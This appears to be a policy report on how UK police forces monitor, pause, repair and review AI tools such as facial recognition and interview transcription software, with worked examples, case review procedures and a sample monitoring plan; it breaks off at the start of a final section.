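Police forces use the facial search in the Police National Database, which the Home Office provides. In *Police*, a written answer to Parliament, the Home Office minister Sarah Jones (2025) said the department commissioned the National Physical Laboratory's test so that forces could check whether they were meeting their equality duty. One chief constable sets the match threshold for all forces on behalf of the National Police Chiefs' Council, according to another Home Office written answer, also titled *Police*.

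The laboratory shared its first findings with the Home Office in March 2024, according to *Police* (Jones, 2026). That date is slightly uncertain because *Biometrics* (Hanson, 2025), a House of Lords answer, gives the same month for when the testing contracts were agreed. The draft findings already pointed to a possible bias, and officials discussed the risks with policing experts.

Police chiefs learned in September 2024 that wrong matches were more common for women, Black people and people aged 40 and under. The chiefs' council ordered a higher match threshold, which greatly reduced the bias. Forces then complained that they were getting fewer leads, and in October the council reversed the change. Liberty Investigates and the Guardian later revealed this from the council's documents. Home Office ministers first heard about the bias that same month.

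The laboratory delivered its final report in April 2025 and updated it for publication in October. The Home Office published it on 4 December, with its consultation on a new legal framework. It listed several responses: forces had received fresh copies of their training and guidance, the chiefs' council had updated its equality assessments, and the department had bought a new algorithm. The public learned about the reversed threshold from journalists several days later.

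The ICO found out in late November 2025, about 20 months after the Home Office saw the draft and 14 months after the police chiefs did. The day after publication, it complained and asked the Home Office for "urgent clarity" so that it could decide what to do. Webster, the Biometrics and Surveillance Camera Commissioner, suggested that the government use its consultation to consider how to keep regulators promptly informed of research and known risks of bias.

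### Fewer possible matches, or fewer correct ones?

The council's documents show that the higher threshold reduced the share of searches returning a possible match from 56% to 14%, or 420 fewer for every 1,000 searches. Because a possible match may be the wrong person, how much the police lost depends on how many of those 420 searches would have found the right person.

Here are two invented cases that fit the same percentages:

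| Per 1,000 searches | Clear images, few people in the database | Poor images, many people in the database |
|---|---|---|
| People who are in the database | 152 | 500 |
| Lower threshold: right person returned | 150 | 450 |
| Lower threshold: only wrong people returned | 410 | 110 |
| Higher threshold: right person returned | 140 | 140 |
| Higher threshold: only wrong people returned | 0 | 0 |
| Correct leads lost by raising the threshold | 10 | 310 |

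In the first case, the software finds people at about the rates the laboratory measured, 99% at the lower threshold and 92% at the higher one. Raising the threshold removes 41 useless results for every correct lead it loses. In the second case, because the images are poor, the software finds 90% of people at the lower threshold and only 28% at the higher one. Raising the threshold then loses almost three correct leads for every useless result it removes.

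The truth could lie anywhere between these cases. Police often search with blurred CCTV frames, which makes the second case more plausible than the laboratory's results suggest. Scottish figures make the first case more plausible. The Scottish Biometrics Commissioner's *Joint assurance review retrospective facial search* counted 81 positive matches or leads from 4,006 searches of two databases (about 2%). Faulty custody photographs may have lowered that figure, so it doesn't transfer directly to England and Wales, but it does show that a search can return faces without producing a lead.

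The chiefs' council could have found out which case applied by having investigators follow up 300 searches, drawn at random from those that returned a face only at the lower threshold. About seven of the 300 would have led to the right person in the first case, and about 221 in the second. With a difference that large, even a rough check would have distinguished between the two cases within weeks.

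The council also had options between the two thresholds. It could have allowed the lower threshold only for serious crimes, or required a second operator to look at the extra faces. At about 25,000 searches a month, a second check on 42% of them would take roughly 1,750 hours if each took ten minutes, or about 40 hours a month for each of the 43 forces. That is a significant amount of extra work, but forces could probably have managed it until new software arrived.

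### The police case and the critics' reply

Forces reversed the change for operational reasons. The council acknowledges in its documents that the higher threshold greatly reduced the bias but had a "significant negative impact on operational effectiveness". Forces said a tactic that had once worked now produced little of value. They could also argue that a person checked every possible match. By November 2025 no force had reported a wrongful arrest arising from a search of the database.

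Pete Fussey, who independently reviewed the Metropolitan Police's use of facial recognition, asked whether the technology is useful only if its users accept bias. He called convenience a weak argument for overriding fundamental rights and noted that wrong matches also waste police time. Liberty (2025) called it "deeply troubling" that police had kept using software they knew was biased.

The word "convenience" is unfair to the police if the second column of the table is closer to the truth, because losing 310 leads in every 1,000 searches would leave many victims without justice. But it was up to the forces to show this, and the public figures count only possible matches.

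HMICFRS found over-reliance on matches, which has since weakened the argument that relies on human checks. Wilding and Booth's *Essex police pauses facial recognition camera use after study finds racial bias* mentions a man whom police arrested for a burglary 100 miles away, in a city he had never visited, after retrospective software confused him with another person of south Asian heritage. His case became public in February 2026, three months after the police had reported no wrongful arrests. The absence of reports is weak reassurance, because forces don't always record their searches and an innocent person may never learn why officers came to their door.

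### The replacement and the official reviews

In December 2025 the Home Office expected the new algorithm to be in use during 2026, but by 4 November 2026 it was saying that forces could start using the algorithm in 2027. At 25,000 a month, police will have run more than 600,000 searches between the reversal and the start of 2027. A temporary decision to accept a bias can last a long time if nobody sets an end date.

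Forces do not seem to have returned to the stricter setting. Police ran 291,341 retrospective searches in the year to March 2026, and 74% returned at least one possible match, according to CaraComp. That is well above the 56% in the council's documents, although the two figures may not cover the same searches or databases. The Home Office and the chiefs' council refused to tell journalists which threshold they were using.

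With the new software, they have another chance to choose triggers before they know the results. The Home Office plans to base the new settings on the laboratory's evidence and other sources, and to let the police change them nationally if necessary. It could decide now how large a difference between groups would require a change, and publish that figure before the first force switches to the new software.

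The government asked HMICFRS to look at whether the bias had affected anyone. In November 2026 the inspectors confirmed that the algorithm is more likely to wrongly flag people from ethnic minorities. Gaps in police records make it hard to tell whether this affected anyone, because someone could have become a suspect without any record of the reason. The ICO was still discussing the bias with the Home Office in March 2026. Its August report on five forces made 107 recommendations, and Local Government Lawyer reports that the forces accepted all of them at least in part. When a force accepts a recommendation only in part, the regulator needs to know which part it rejected and why.

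### How Essex Police responded to a warning

Essex Police asked University of Cambridge researchers to study its live facial recognition in the first half of 2025. In one trial, 188 paid actors walked past working cameras on police vans in Chelmsford. At the force's normal match threshold, 55 on Corsight's scale, the system correctly identified only 50.7% of the people on the watchlist. It identified men more often than women, and Black participants significantly more often than participants from other ethnic groups.

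The main ethnic difference was therefore in correct identifications. A Black person on the watchlist was more likely than a white person on it to set off an alert. This gives wanted people unequal chances of getting away, but doesn't in itself put innocent people at greater risk. In the Police National Database, the difference was in false matches.

The Essex results also showed some sign of that problem. The system misidentified six participants, and four of them were Black, although Black people made up only a quarter of the sample. By chance alone, at least four of the six would be Black about one time in 27. Six errors are too few to measure any gap, but they are a good reason to run a larger test.

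The force's own assessment reported one false alert in more than 383,000 match attempts. That is an excellent record, but it excludes cases where the tool failed to identify someone on the watchlist. The force learned of the difference in correct identifications only because it had paid for a trial in which the researchers knew who was on the watchlist.

Essex Police then stopped using the cameras. When the ICO published its audit in March 2026, the last deployment on the force's list was its 77th, on 26 August 2025. The force told Computer Weekly that it had paused because of the potential bias, worked with the supplier to review the results and "seek to update the software", and then commissioned another study.

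The ICO audited the force in November 2025, after the pause had begun. The auditors recorded that the force had raised the risks with its facial recognition working group and its strategic board. They gave it the second-highest grade for data protection in live facial recognition and the highest for retrospective searches, but told it to reduce the risks before using the live cameras again. The public learned of the pause from the audit, nearly seven months after the last deployment.

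In March 2026 Essex Police said that the second study had found no statistically relevant bias. The force said it had revised its policies and procedures and was "now confident" that it could start using the cameras again. The National Physical Laboratory also published a test of Corsight's software that month. At a threshold of 55, the software correctly identified 94% of Black men and 86% of white men, a difference that was not statistically significant. The gap was in the same direction as in Cambridge's trial, so the laboratory's result doesn't show that Cambridge was wrong.

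The difference in overall detection rates is harder to explain. The rate was 89% in the laboratory but about 51% on the street in Chelmsford. The cameras' position, the light or the software version might explain the fall. Whatever the cause, a fall of that size should be enough on its own to meet an action trigger.

Essex handled its warning better than the national bodies handled theirs, but its decision was easier. A force can send out officers without a camera van, while switching off the national search would affect every force at once. Essex's decision to restart is less convincing than its decision to pause. If the supplier did update the software, Essex needs to show that the second study tested the version it will now use. It also needs to show that the study was large enough to detect the difference Cambridge found.

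A force can avoid much of this uncertainty by writing down its conditions for restarting on the day it pauses the tool. Essex, for example, might have required a detection rate of at least 80% in a street trial and a gap between groups of no more than five percentage points. A force that chooses the conditions after the retest can fit them to the results, just as it can when it chooses a trigger after the count.

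### Who may override a trigger

Sometimes a force will have good reason to keep using a tool after a result reaches the pause trigger. It may be looking for a kidnapped child, or the only alternative may be worse. A regulator could allow this on four conditions:

- The chief officer makes the decision personally. The delivery team and the units that use the tool can give evidence but can't decide.
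- The decision is in writing before the tool continues, except in an emergency, when the chief officer has 24 hours to write it down.
- It expires after 30 days unless the chief officer renews it with new evidence.
- The regulator receives a copy and can object.

One chief constable sets the national database's threshold, but every force has its own equality duty, which it can't delegate. When forces share a system, every chief constable should therefore receive the test results and the reasons for the decision, and be able to apply a stricter setting or extra checks locally.

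The written reasons should contain:

1. the result, the trigger it reached and the date
2. the expected number of correct and wrong outputs under each option, for each group where the data allow
3. the restrictions the force considered, and why it rejected any of them
4. the extra checks that will apply while the tool continues
5. any objections, including those from staff and the ethics committee
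6. the evidence that would change the decision

Based on public information, the chiefs' council could not have completed the second item in October 2024, because the fall from 56% to 14% reflects only the number of possible matches, not how many were correct. If the council had been required to complete that item, someone might have checked a sample before reversing the change.

The rule should also cover changes to settings, which can have the same effect as an override. Biometric Update's *UK regulators pan patchwork policy for law enforcement facial recognition* notes that police can lower the match threshold of live systems without a judge's approval. Requiring a judge's approval for every adjustment would be excessive, but if a force has raised a threshold because of a warning, lowering it again should need the same signature as restarting the tool.

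Regulators can also set stricter triggers for more dangerous uses. In *Government consultation on a new legal framework for law enforcement use*, Oswald, McCartney and colleagues (2026) propose sorting uses of biometric technology into low, medium and high risk, with independent approval before any high-risk use. A regulator could keep using these categories after launch. During an investigation, it might then stop police from using the software to search for suspects but let them continue using it to identify a dead body.

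### When the clock starts

A deadline for telling the regulator is of little use if the force decides when it starts. For the national database, a seven-day deadline that ran from the final report would have expired in April 2025. If it had run from the first draft, the ICO would have learned of the finding about a year earlier, before the police chiefs raised the threshold and lowered it again. The deadline should run from when anyone in the operating body, or in a department that provides the tool, has a credible finding in writing. The first notice can be a single page describing the finding and how uncertain it is. The EU's planned rules on serious incidents also set a deadline in days.

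Forces might respond to a reporting requirement by testing less, since they would report only the problems they find. The equality duty already requires them to look for problems, and treating a missed check as a trigger would remove most of the advantage of not testing. The regulator can help by treating a prompt report as a sign of good management and penalising only concealment. The regulator could also receive more reports than it can read, so only the two higher levels should require immediate notice.

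The government's planned watchdog would also depend on these reports, because it can't seek a court injunction over a problem nobody has reported. An injunction takes time to prepare, so someone inside the force will still make most decisions to pause a tool.

### Working without the tool

Managers will find it very hard to pause a tool if they have no other way to do the work. The College of Policing already advises forces to have a contingency plan, and a regulator could specify what goes into one. For each tool, the plan should state the replacement method, which staff can use it, how many cases they can handle in a day and which cases come first.

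If a force pauses retrospective facial recognition, investigators could circulate the image to local officers or appeal to the public, starting with the most serious crimes. Officers could carry a short list of photographs in place of live facial recognition cameras. A force that pauses a transcription tool needs people who can type up interviews and a rule for choosing which interviews can wait. Probation staff who lose a risk score could go back to the previous tool, if someone has maintained it.

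The methods that replace a paused tool also make mistakes. Officers who recognise faces from memory may well do worse than the software, and they have their own biases. The plan for a pause should therefore include whatever the force knows about the replacement's error rate, so that the person deciding on the pause can compare it with the tool's. If the tool is still clearly better for some task, the force has a good argument for restricting it to that task.

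The force should also practise working without the tool. Once a year, a team could do this for a day and count the cases it finishes. If it finishes 30 of the usual 100, the backlog would grow by 70 cases a day during a full pause. The force can then train more people, or arrange for a neighbouring force with a different supplier to take the urgent cases.

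## Correcting the tool and the cases it affected

Pausing a tool prevents new errors but doesn't correct old ones. The operating body then has to repair the tool and, separately, correct the decisions the tool has already influenced. Guidance often treats these as one job. The College of Policing, for example, advises forces to review, retest and retrain a tool that reaches an action trigger. A force could do all of that well while someone stays in prison because of a transcript from the old version.

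The delivery team understands the software and can correct it, but it has a reason to hope that the fault affected few cases, so investigators and lawyers from outside the team should review the cases. They can start as soon as someone confirms the fault, before anyone knows how to fix it.

### Choosing a repair

The right fix depends on what caused the error. Changing the point values in PATTERN, the US prison risk tool, would not have corrected the scores that staff had added up wrong by hand.

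| Repair | When it suits | Main risk |
|---|---|---|
| Change a setting | The software works, but the match threshold or the standing instructions are wrong. | One kind of error falls and another rises. |
| Return to an earlier version | The fault arrived with an update. | Old faults and security holes come back. |
| Retrain the model | The model learned from poor or outdated data. | The work can take months, and new errors may appear. |
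| Narrow the permitted use | The tool does some tasks well and others badly. | Staff carry on as before. |
| Withdraw the tool | No repair works, or the checking costs more than the tool saves. | The work moves to a method with errors of its own. |

The first two can take effect within hours, if the supplier allows them. An earlier version still needs a quick test, in case the cameras, forms or record systems have changed since it was last used. The force has to test a retrained model as if it were a new tool.

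Narrowing a tool's permitted uses may be easy, but it works only if staff obey the new limit. Derbyshire Constabulary approved Microsoft Copilot in May 2025 for tasks such as drafting reports, and barred officers from entering operational, sensitive or personal data. According to TechSpot's *UK detective investigated for allegedly using Microsoft Copilot to make decisions* (2026), a senior detective there is now accused of entering such data. Whatever the investigation finds, a technical block is safer than a written rule. For example, the force could have its software reject any text that contains a crime reference number.

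A force that withdraws a tool should keep a working copy as well as the logs, if the contract allows, so that a defence expert can reproduce a disputed output.

### What to show before restarting

A repair can seem to work because the team designed it around errors it already knew about. Suppose a delivery team finds 60 passages in which a transcription tool dropped the word "not", and adjusts the tool until it transcribes all 60 correctly. This shows little about whether the repair works on other passages, because the team fitted the tool to these 60.

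The team should instead set aside 30 of the 60 passages before it starts and not use them until the repair is finished. If the repaired tool gets all 30 right, the team can be 95% confident that the fault remains in fewer than about one in ten such passages. To check for new faults, the team also needs ordinary recordings that were not used in the repair. If the tool makes no serious errors on 300 of these, the team can be 95% confident that it makes them in fewer than about 1% of such recordings. If the tool fails either test and the team adjusts it again, the next test needs new material, because the team has already seen the old set. Someone outside the team should choose and hold this material.

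A regulator could ask for the following before a tool goes back into use:

- an explanation of the cause, with a demonstration that the old version produces the fault and the repaired one does not
- results on data that nobody used to design the repair
- a rerun of the original baseline tests, including the comparisons between groups
- the exact version and settings behind these results, which Essex Police would need to show for its own restart
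- a limited first period, perhaps one team for a month, with a larger sample of outputs checked by hand

A force that only changes a setting can produce all this in days. A retrained tool will take longer to test, because its errors could now occur in any kind of case.

### Reviewing past decisions

Repairing the tool does nothing for a person whose case file already contains the error. The case review has six steps:

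1. **Fix the period.** It runs from the last test that the tool passed to the moment when the faulty version stopped producing outputs. The date of the first complaint is usually too late a starting point.
2. **Find every case that used the output.** Copies may have gone to prosecutors, probation staff or other forces. The search should include cases that police dropped, because a summary that left out a threat may have cost a victim a prosecution. The force should also suspend the routine deletion of recordings at once, or the reviewers may have nothing to check against.
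3. **Rank the cases by consequence.** People in custody come first, whether they are awaiting trial or serving a sentence. After them come people with a trial date soon, those living under bail or licence conditions, and children or victims who may need protection. Closed cases with no lasting effect can wait.
4. **Tell prosecutors, the defence and the courts.** A short first notice should give the tool, the dates and the type of error. It should go to both sides at the same time, without waiting for the full review.
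5. **Decide again without the output.** A person who did not make the original decision should make the new one, from the recording or other source material.
6. **Record the result.** The decision stands, the decision changes, or the reviewers can't tell. The force should count the last group separately, since a missing recording doesn't show that a case was sound.

A reviewer reconsidering a decision has to delete the false sentence and also discount any evidence it led to. Suppose a detective read a false line from a transcript to a suspect, who became confused and gave an answer that looked evasive. The suspect did give that answer, but the question rested on an error, so the reviewer has to set both aside.

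In *R (LYC) v Director of Public Prosecutions*, decided on 29 October 2026, the High Court considered how much a false citation mattered to a decision to continue a prosecution. The claimant, now 14, faces prosecution over something he allegedly did at 11. In April a senior prosecutor decided to continue the case, and the written record of that decision referred three times to a nonexistent Court of Appeal judgment. Bot Mutiny's *CPS Prosecutor Relied on Nonexistent Case in Decision to Prosecute Child* (2026) reports that the judges called the prosecutor's explanation "unsatisfactory" but held that the error did not change the outcome. The Guardian understands that the citation came from an AI answer to an internet search.

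A more senior prosecutor had confirmed the decision six days after it was made, so a second approval is not a sufficient check. The defence found the mistake within two weeks of receiving the written record, but the Crown Prosecution Service did not send it until 7 October, more than five months after the decision.

### How missing logs enlarge the review

A hypothetical police force records 400 interviews a week. Some of its teams use a transcription tool, and some of those teams receive a faulty update. The fault lasts 11 weeks and changes the meaning of 30 transcripts. Checking one interview against its recording takes an hour, and four reviewers can together check about 148 interviews a week.

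| What the force's logs show | Interviews to check | Time for four reviewers |
|---|---|---|
| Tool, version and case number | 600 | 4 weeks |
| Tool and case number, but no version | 1,100 | 7 weeks |
| No log, but the supplier can date the update | 4,400 | 30 weeks |
| No log and no date, with the last clean test 26 weeks ago | 10,400 | 70 weeks |

The force finds the same 30 transcripts in all four reviews. It spends 20 hours on checking per transcript found when it has complete logs, and almost 350 hours when it has no log and no date.

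Ranking the cases so that people in custody come first limits the damage. If one interview in 30 put someone in custody, reviewers with good logs could check those 20 cases in a day. With no log and no date, they would have about 350 such cases to check, which would take a little over two weeks. Everyone else might wait more than a year, and some would finish their sentences or community orders before their cases were reviewed.

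To shorten the queue, the force could run every recording through a different transcription product and have people check only the interviews where the two transcripts disagree about something important. The second product may make some of the same errors as the first, so the reviewers should also check a random sample of interviews where the transcripts agree.

### The Derbyshire investigations

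Two investigations at Derbyshire Constabulary are now testing how the system reviews past cases. Neither had produced a public finding as of the latest reports, from August and October 2026, so the claims about the officers' conduct remain allegations.

The force confirmed in June that it was investigating an officer for perverting the course of justice. The officer allegedly used AI to create evidential material in a number of cases. Police Professional's *Officer under criminal investigation over alleged AI-generated evidence* (2026) reports that the force had removed the officer from frontline duties and that nobody had been arrested. Irish Legal News gives more detail, citing unnamed sources who allege that a detective had a chatbot write victim impact statements and case summaries for prosecutors, and told it to make them as powerful as possible and likely to support a charge. The detective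 had worked on several rape investigations. There were still no charges in late August.

The case reported in October concerns alleged misconduct by a senior detective. Derbyshire referred it on 23 June, after an internal review, to the Independent Office for Police Conduct (IOPC), which has been investigating independently of the force since August. TechSpot, citing the BBC, reports that the detective allegedly used Copilot to form policy decisions, assess risk and justify decisions in criminal investigations between May 2025 and June 2026. The detective has received a gross misconduct notice, which sets out an allegation and is not a finding.

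These are probably two different officers. Daily News' *Senior UK Police Detective Investigated for Using AI to Maintain Case Records* describes the October case as involving a detective chief inspector and the June case as a separate incident with another officer, but it is a short summary without sources and can't confirm this alone. The allegations also differ, since one is about creating evidence and the other about making and recording decisions. But the force had not given the name or rank of the officer in the June case, and the referral to the IOPC came only about a week after the criminal investigation made the news.

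If the June allegations are true, the chatbot did what the detective asked, so there may be nothing wrong with the tool and only the cases would need correcting. Reviewers would need to compare each document with its source, which for a victim impact statement means checking it with the victim. Someone who has already been through a rape trial may have to go over the statement again, and even if the victim told the truth, the conviction could be overturned because of a detective's embellishments.

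The October allegations would call for a different review. The evidence could be sound even if the investigator's recorded reasons for decisions are not. Defence lawyers use those records at trial to look for flaws in an investigation. A reviewer would have to ask which leads the investigator ruled out, and whether a colleague working without Copilot would have followed them.

The Crown Prosecution Service has confirmed it is contacting defence lawyers and courts about cases that the June allegations may affect. Several rape convictions are under review, but the service has not disclosed how many. Public reports do not give the period under review, an order of priority or a deadline. Some secrecy is reasonable during a criminal investigation, but prosecutors could publish the number of cases and the review method without naming anyone.

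Derbyshire has informed PoliceAI and says it will share any lessons once the inquiries are complete, which may take years. Daily News also mentions a Gloucestershire staff member who lost their job for repeatedly getting around security restrictions to use chatbots for police work. Other forces therefore have reason to search their own files now.

### What an affected person can do now

Someone who suspects that an AI tool harmed their case has several routes, each with its own purpose.

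| Route | What it can achieve | Main limit |
|---|---|---|
| Complaint to the force, or to the IOPC in serious cases | An investigation, an apology or discipline | It can't overturn a conviction. |
| Disclosure before or during a trial | Material that weakens the prosecution or helps the defence | Someone in the police has to know that the material exists. |
| Appeal | A court can quash an unsafe conviction. | The usual limit after a Crown Court trial is 28 days, though the court can extend it. |
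| Data protection request | A copy of the person's data, and correction of errors | The force can withhold data to protect an investigation, and may restrict the use of evidence instead of changing it. |
| Equality claim | Compensation for discrimination, or a ruling that the force breached the equality duty | The limit is normally six months for discrimination and three for judicial review. |

A person who has run out of appeals can apply to the Criminal Cases Review Commission, which can send a case back to the courts. This matters most for people who pleaded guilty in a magistrates' court, since they usually can't appeal against the conviction themselves.

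The time limits are too short for faults that emerge this slowly. By the time the public heard about the bias in the national database, anyone wrongly matched when the Home Office first saw the findings would have needed special permission to bring an equality claim.

A lawyer who suspects AI use can ask the questions that Simon Thorne of Cardiff Metropolitan University suggests in Police Professional: what information the AI received, what it produced, whether anyone checked every claim against the original evidence, what people then changed, and whether a complete record of the exchange exists. If the answer is "we don't know", the lawyer can ask the court how far it should rely on the document.

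Most people never get that far. Police in England and Wales have no specific duty to label documents that AI helped write. A facial recognition match may serve only as a lead and never become evidence. Defendants who plead guilty early see much less of the prosecution's material than those who go to trial. Someone whose risk score excluded them from a support programme may not know the programme existed. In the LYC case, the false citation was discovered because the boy's lawyers were challenging the decision in the High Court, which few defendants do.

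### Should there be a duty to notify people?

Prosecutors are already expected to disclose material that emerges after a conviction and could cast doubt on its safety. But this depends on someone looking for the material and recognising what it means. No general rule obliges a police force that finds that a tool is faulty to trace the people it affected and tell them.

Experience with corrupt officers suggests what happens without such a rule. Researchers at York Law School and the charity APPEAL found that at least 64 police officers went to prison between 2023 and 2026, and that the authorities had no legal duty to review those officers' earlier cases. The University of York's *Researchers call for automatic reviews of convictions linked to imprisoned police officers* (2026) describes the convictions that rested on Derek Ridgewell, a corrupt British Transport Police detective. Since 2018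 the Court of Appeal has overturned the convictions of 13 people, who had lived with them for a total of 623 years, an average of about 48 years each.

The researchers propose an automatic review whenever an officer receives an immediate prison sentence. Police and prosecutors would identify every finished case in which the officer played a material role, and would have to notify anyone whose conviction might be unsafe. Independent overseers would supervise those decisions. The proposal would not yet cover Derbyshire, where no officer has been convicted, and it would never cover a faulty tool, because only an officer's imprisonment triggers a review. The same method would work for tools if a confirmed fault triggered it.

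A very small pilot by the Crown Prosecution Service (CPS) supports telling people, though it concerned victims and not defendants. In four areas, prosecutors who planned to drop a rape or sexual assault case offered the victim a review first. Of the 28 victims offered a review, 14 asked for one. Prosecutors reversed two of the decisions, so two prosecutions continued that would otherwise have ended.

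There are serious arguments against a broad duty to notify. In the invented transcription example, 600 people would receive a letter, but only 30 of them would have a transcript whose meaning had changed. Some of the other 570 would be victims, who might fear needlessly that a conviction would be overturned. Courts could face hundreds of hopeless appeals. A notice could also alert a suspect to a live investigation. And a police force that has to write to everyone may be less willing to look for faults.

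Most of these objections apply to a duty to tell everyone whose case involved AI, and they are much weaker against a duty to tell people about a serious error. A force could notify the 30 people and anyone whose recording is missing, and tell the lawyers in the remaining cases that it found nothing. A live investigation may justify a delay, but the force should have to set a date to review the decision.

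The harder problem is who judges whether an error is serious. The force has an interest in finding that it isn't, and the LYC judgment shows that even a plainly false statement may make no legal difference. The York proposal for independent oversight seems right. JUSTICE wants the planned oversight body for biometric technologies to be able to compel information and publish its decisions. With those powers, the body could check a sample of the cases in which a force chose not to disclose an error.

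For everyone else, naming the tool and its version in the case file would take very little effort. JUSTICE also wants a legal duty to publish evaluations of these technologies. If a force then reported that a version was faulty from March to May, a solicitor whose client gave an interview in April could check the file for that version and ask for the recording.

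## Writing guidance that delivery teams can use

A delivery team can measure errors, keep logs and act on triggers only if someone assigns each task to a named person and sets a date for it. Police guidance is rarely that specific. The College of Policing's *Building AI-enabled tools and systems* (2025) is for project leads, who should read it alongside six other documents, including the police chiefs' AI strategy, covenant and playbook. A project lead could read all seven and still be unsure what to check from day to day.

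### Four instructions and what they leave out

A usable monitoring instruction tells the team who does what, when, with what data, and what result counts as a failure. British teams already have four documents to try this test on:

- PROBabLE Futures and the National Police Chiefs' Council wrote the Responsible AI Checklist. The College of Policing's *Selecting and working with suppliers* (2025) recommends it to forces that are assessing an AI product.
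- The chiefs' council published its AI Playbook for Policing in 2025.
- The Alan Turing Institute, the UK's national institute for data science and AI, worked with Ministry of Justice staff on a set of ethics exercises. The Alan Turing Institute's *Deployment Phase Activity Booklet* (2025) covers tools that are going live or already in use.
- The Equality and Human Rights Commission (EHRC) has a 10-step guide to considering equality in policy making. Local Government Lawyer's *Equalities watchdog issues guides on considering equality in policy making* lists the steps.

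The table takes one instruction from each. The checklist wording follows the Society of Evidence Based Policing's *Beyond Responsible AI*, and the playbook wording follows Jorgensen and colleagues.

| Document | Instruction | Who? | When? | What data? | What is a failure? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Checklist | Consider whether the tool supports accurate and relevant decisions | No | No | No | No |
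| Playbook | Make sure evaluations capture differences by race | No | No | Partly | No |
| Booklet | "Is performance variation between demographic groups being tracked?" | In another question | No | Partly | In another question |
| 10-step guide | "Collect evidence to monitor actual impact" | No | After the decision | No | No |

The booklet comes closest. Its other questions cover whether someone is accountable for watching the main indicators, whether there is a process for results outside a "pre-defined threshold", and whether the team has a fallback if the tool fails. But each of the 17 questions takes a yes or no answer and some supporting evidence, so a team can truthfully answer "yes" without naming the accountable person or stating the threshold. Some questions are also hard to answer, such as "Have any gaps in the human feedback mechanism for errors been recorded?" A "yes" could mean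 that the team keeps good records or that its safeguards have gaps.

The 10-step guide has a sensible order. A public body plans its monitoring at step 3, before anyone makes the decision, and takes the results back to the decision makers at step 10. However, the guide covers every kind of policy, so it can't be expected to give an error rate for transcription software.

The playbook gives the most specific instruction on bias, but Jorgensen and colleagues found that guidance of this kind offers little help on how to do the evaluation. They add that forces rarely carry out or publish such evaluations.

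### Rewriting "monitor for bias"

The EHRC's *Artificial intelligence in public services* (2022) gives the example of a police force that discovers its facial recognition is reinforcing bias. The force suspends the system, looks into retraining it on unbiased data, and then monitors the new version to "make sure it does not lead to discriminatory outcomes". A team could learn from this example that suspending a tool is a respectable choice, but not how to monitor one.

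Here is the same instruction, rewritten for software that transcribes police interviews:

> In the first three weeks of each quarter, the force's performance analyst randomly selects 100 interviews with Black speakers and 100 with white speakers from the previous quarter's output log, using the ethnicity each speaker gave. A trained reviewer compares ten minutes of each transcript with the recording. If one group has at least eight more passages with a meaning-changing error than the other, the analyst tells the tool's owner the same day, and the owner opens an investigation within two working days. The owner does the same if the check is late.

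The analyst works outside the delivery team, which may be reluctant to find fault with its own tool. The dates let an inspector look up whether someone did a check in April, for example, because an instruction to monitor "regularly" sets no deadline.

The sample compares only two groups, chosen in advance, to limit false alarms. A force might choose different groups if it interviews many people with a particular accent or first language. Reviewers check ten minutes of an interview because checking all of it would take an hour or more. The starting point should be random, since the opening minutes of an interview are mostly names and the police caution.

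A meaning-changing error is one that alters who did something, what they did, when or where it happened, or whether the speaker said yes or no. Suppliers may offer other scores, such as BLEU, ROUGE and BERTScore, which compare the software's text with a reference text. Ogbonna and colleagues warn that these scores measure similarity and can miss the meaning or effect of an error.

The threshold of eight is a compromise between false alarms and missed changes. Suppose tests before launch found a meaning-changing error in 6% of passages for both groups. If nothing has changed, chance alone will produce a gap of eight or more in about 3% of quarters. If the rate for one group triples to 18%, the check will catch it about five times in six, but it will catch a doubling to 12% only about one time in three. Unlike the vague version, a specific number lets regulators discuss whether to pay for a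 larger sample to make the check more sensitive.

The instruction doesn't require the analyst to prove that the software caused the gap. There may be another cause, such as officers recording one group more often in noisy rooms. The owner still has to find the cause, because the speakers are worse off whatever it is.

### A completed monitoring plan

Teams also need an example of a finished plan. The Council on Criminal Justice's *AI User Decision Framework* (2026), written for American agencies, has a five-page template for classifying a tool and a six-page template for planning its introduction. Its appendix on ongoing monitoring is only one page, which may be enough if the page is specific.

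The plan below is for an invented force that records about 400 interviews a week. All the numbers are illustrative.

| Item | Entry |
|---|---|
| Tool | Interview transcriber, version 4.2, live from 11 January 2027 |
| Approved use | First transcripts of recorded interviews in English. No summaries and no interviews through an interpreter. No sexual offence cases until August, and then only if the April and July checks pass. |
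| Owner | Detective Superintendent, Investigation Standards, ext. 2210. Can stop the tool. |
| Deputy | Duty superintendent, ext. 2000, nights and weekends. Can also stop the tool. |
| Checks | Performance analyst, ext. 2345, with two trained reviewers |
| Baseline | Meaning-changing errors in 24 of 400 passages (6%). Typists made them in 20 of the same 400 (5%). |
| What speakers hear | The interviewer explains that software will transcribe the recording and that the speaker can ask for a typist instead. |
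| If the tool stops | Four typists handle 60 interviews a week, starting with people in custody. Officers write up the rest. |
| Outside contacts | Supplier's fault line, ext. 2601. Prosecutors' disclosure lead, ext. 2602. Regulator's duty desk, ext. 2603. |
| End date | 31 January 2028, or earlier if the approved use changes |

| Check | Sample | When | Action trigger | Response |
|---|---|---|---|---|
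| Gap between groups | 100 passages from Black speakers and 100 from white speakers | First three weeks of each quarter | A gap of 8 passages | Owner investigates. |
| Error level | The same 200 passages | Same | Errors in 12 passages in either group | Owner investigates. At 20, typists take over all interviews in custody cases. |
| Serious errors | Every report from staff, lawyers or the public | Daily | One error that reached a prosecutor | Owner restricts the tool, tells the prosecutor that day and tells the regulator within seven days. If someone was wrongly arrested, owner pauses the tool and tells the regulator within 72 hours. |
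| Unannounced changes | 20 fixed recordings | Every Monday | Any change in meaning | Owner calls the supplier within one working day. |
| Known updates | The 400 baseline passages | Before each new version | More errors than the old version, overall or in one group | Old version stays, or the tool stops. |
| Officers' checking | 40 planted errors in a test queue | March and September | Officers catch fewer than 24 | A second person checks every transcript until a retest. |
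| Late checks | This plan | Monthly | One missed date | Owner investigates. A second miss in a row restricts the tool. |
| Value | Total staff time on 50 interviews, with and without the tool | Each January | No time saved and no fall in errors | Chief officer decides whether to keep the tool. |

The delay for sexual offence cases follows Ogbonna and colleagues' recommendation that forces test language models on less sensitive crimes, such as shoplifting, before more serious ones. The announcement to speakers comes from the same workshop, where participants pointed out that someone in distress may not be able to give meaningful consent and that a person can withdraw consent later. They suggested that a force may therefore need another legal basis for using the tool, but should still tell people about it.

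The quarterly check is most of the work. At 20 minutes a passage, 200 passages take about 67 hours. If the second reviewer repeats 40 of them, the total is 80 hours a quarter, or about six hours a week.

### What makes people use guidance

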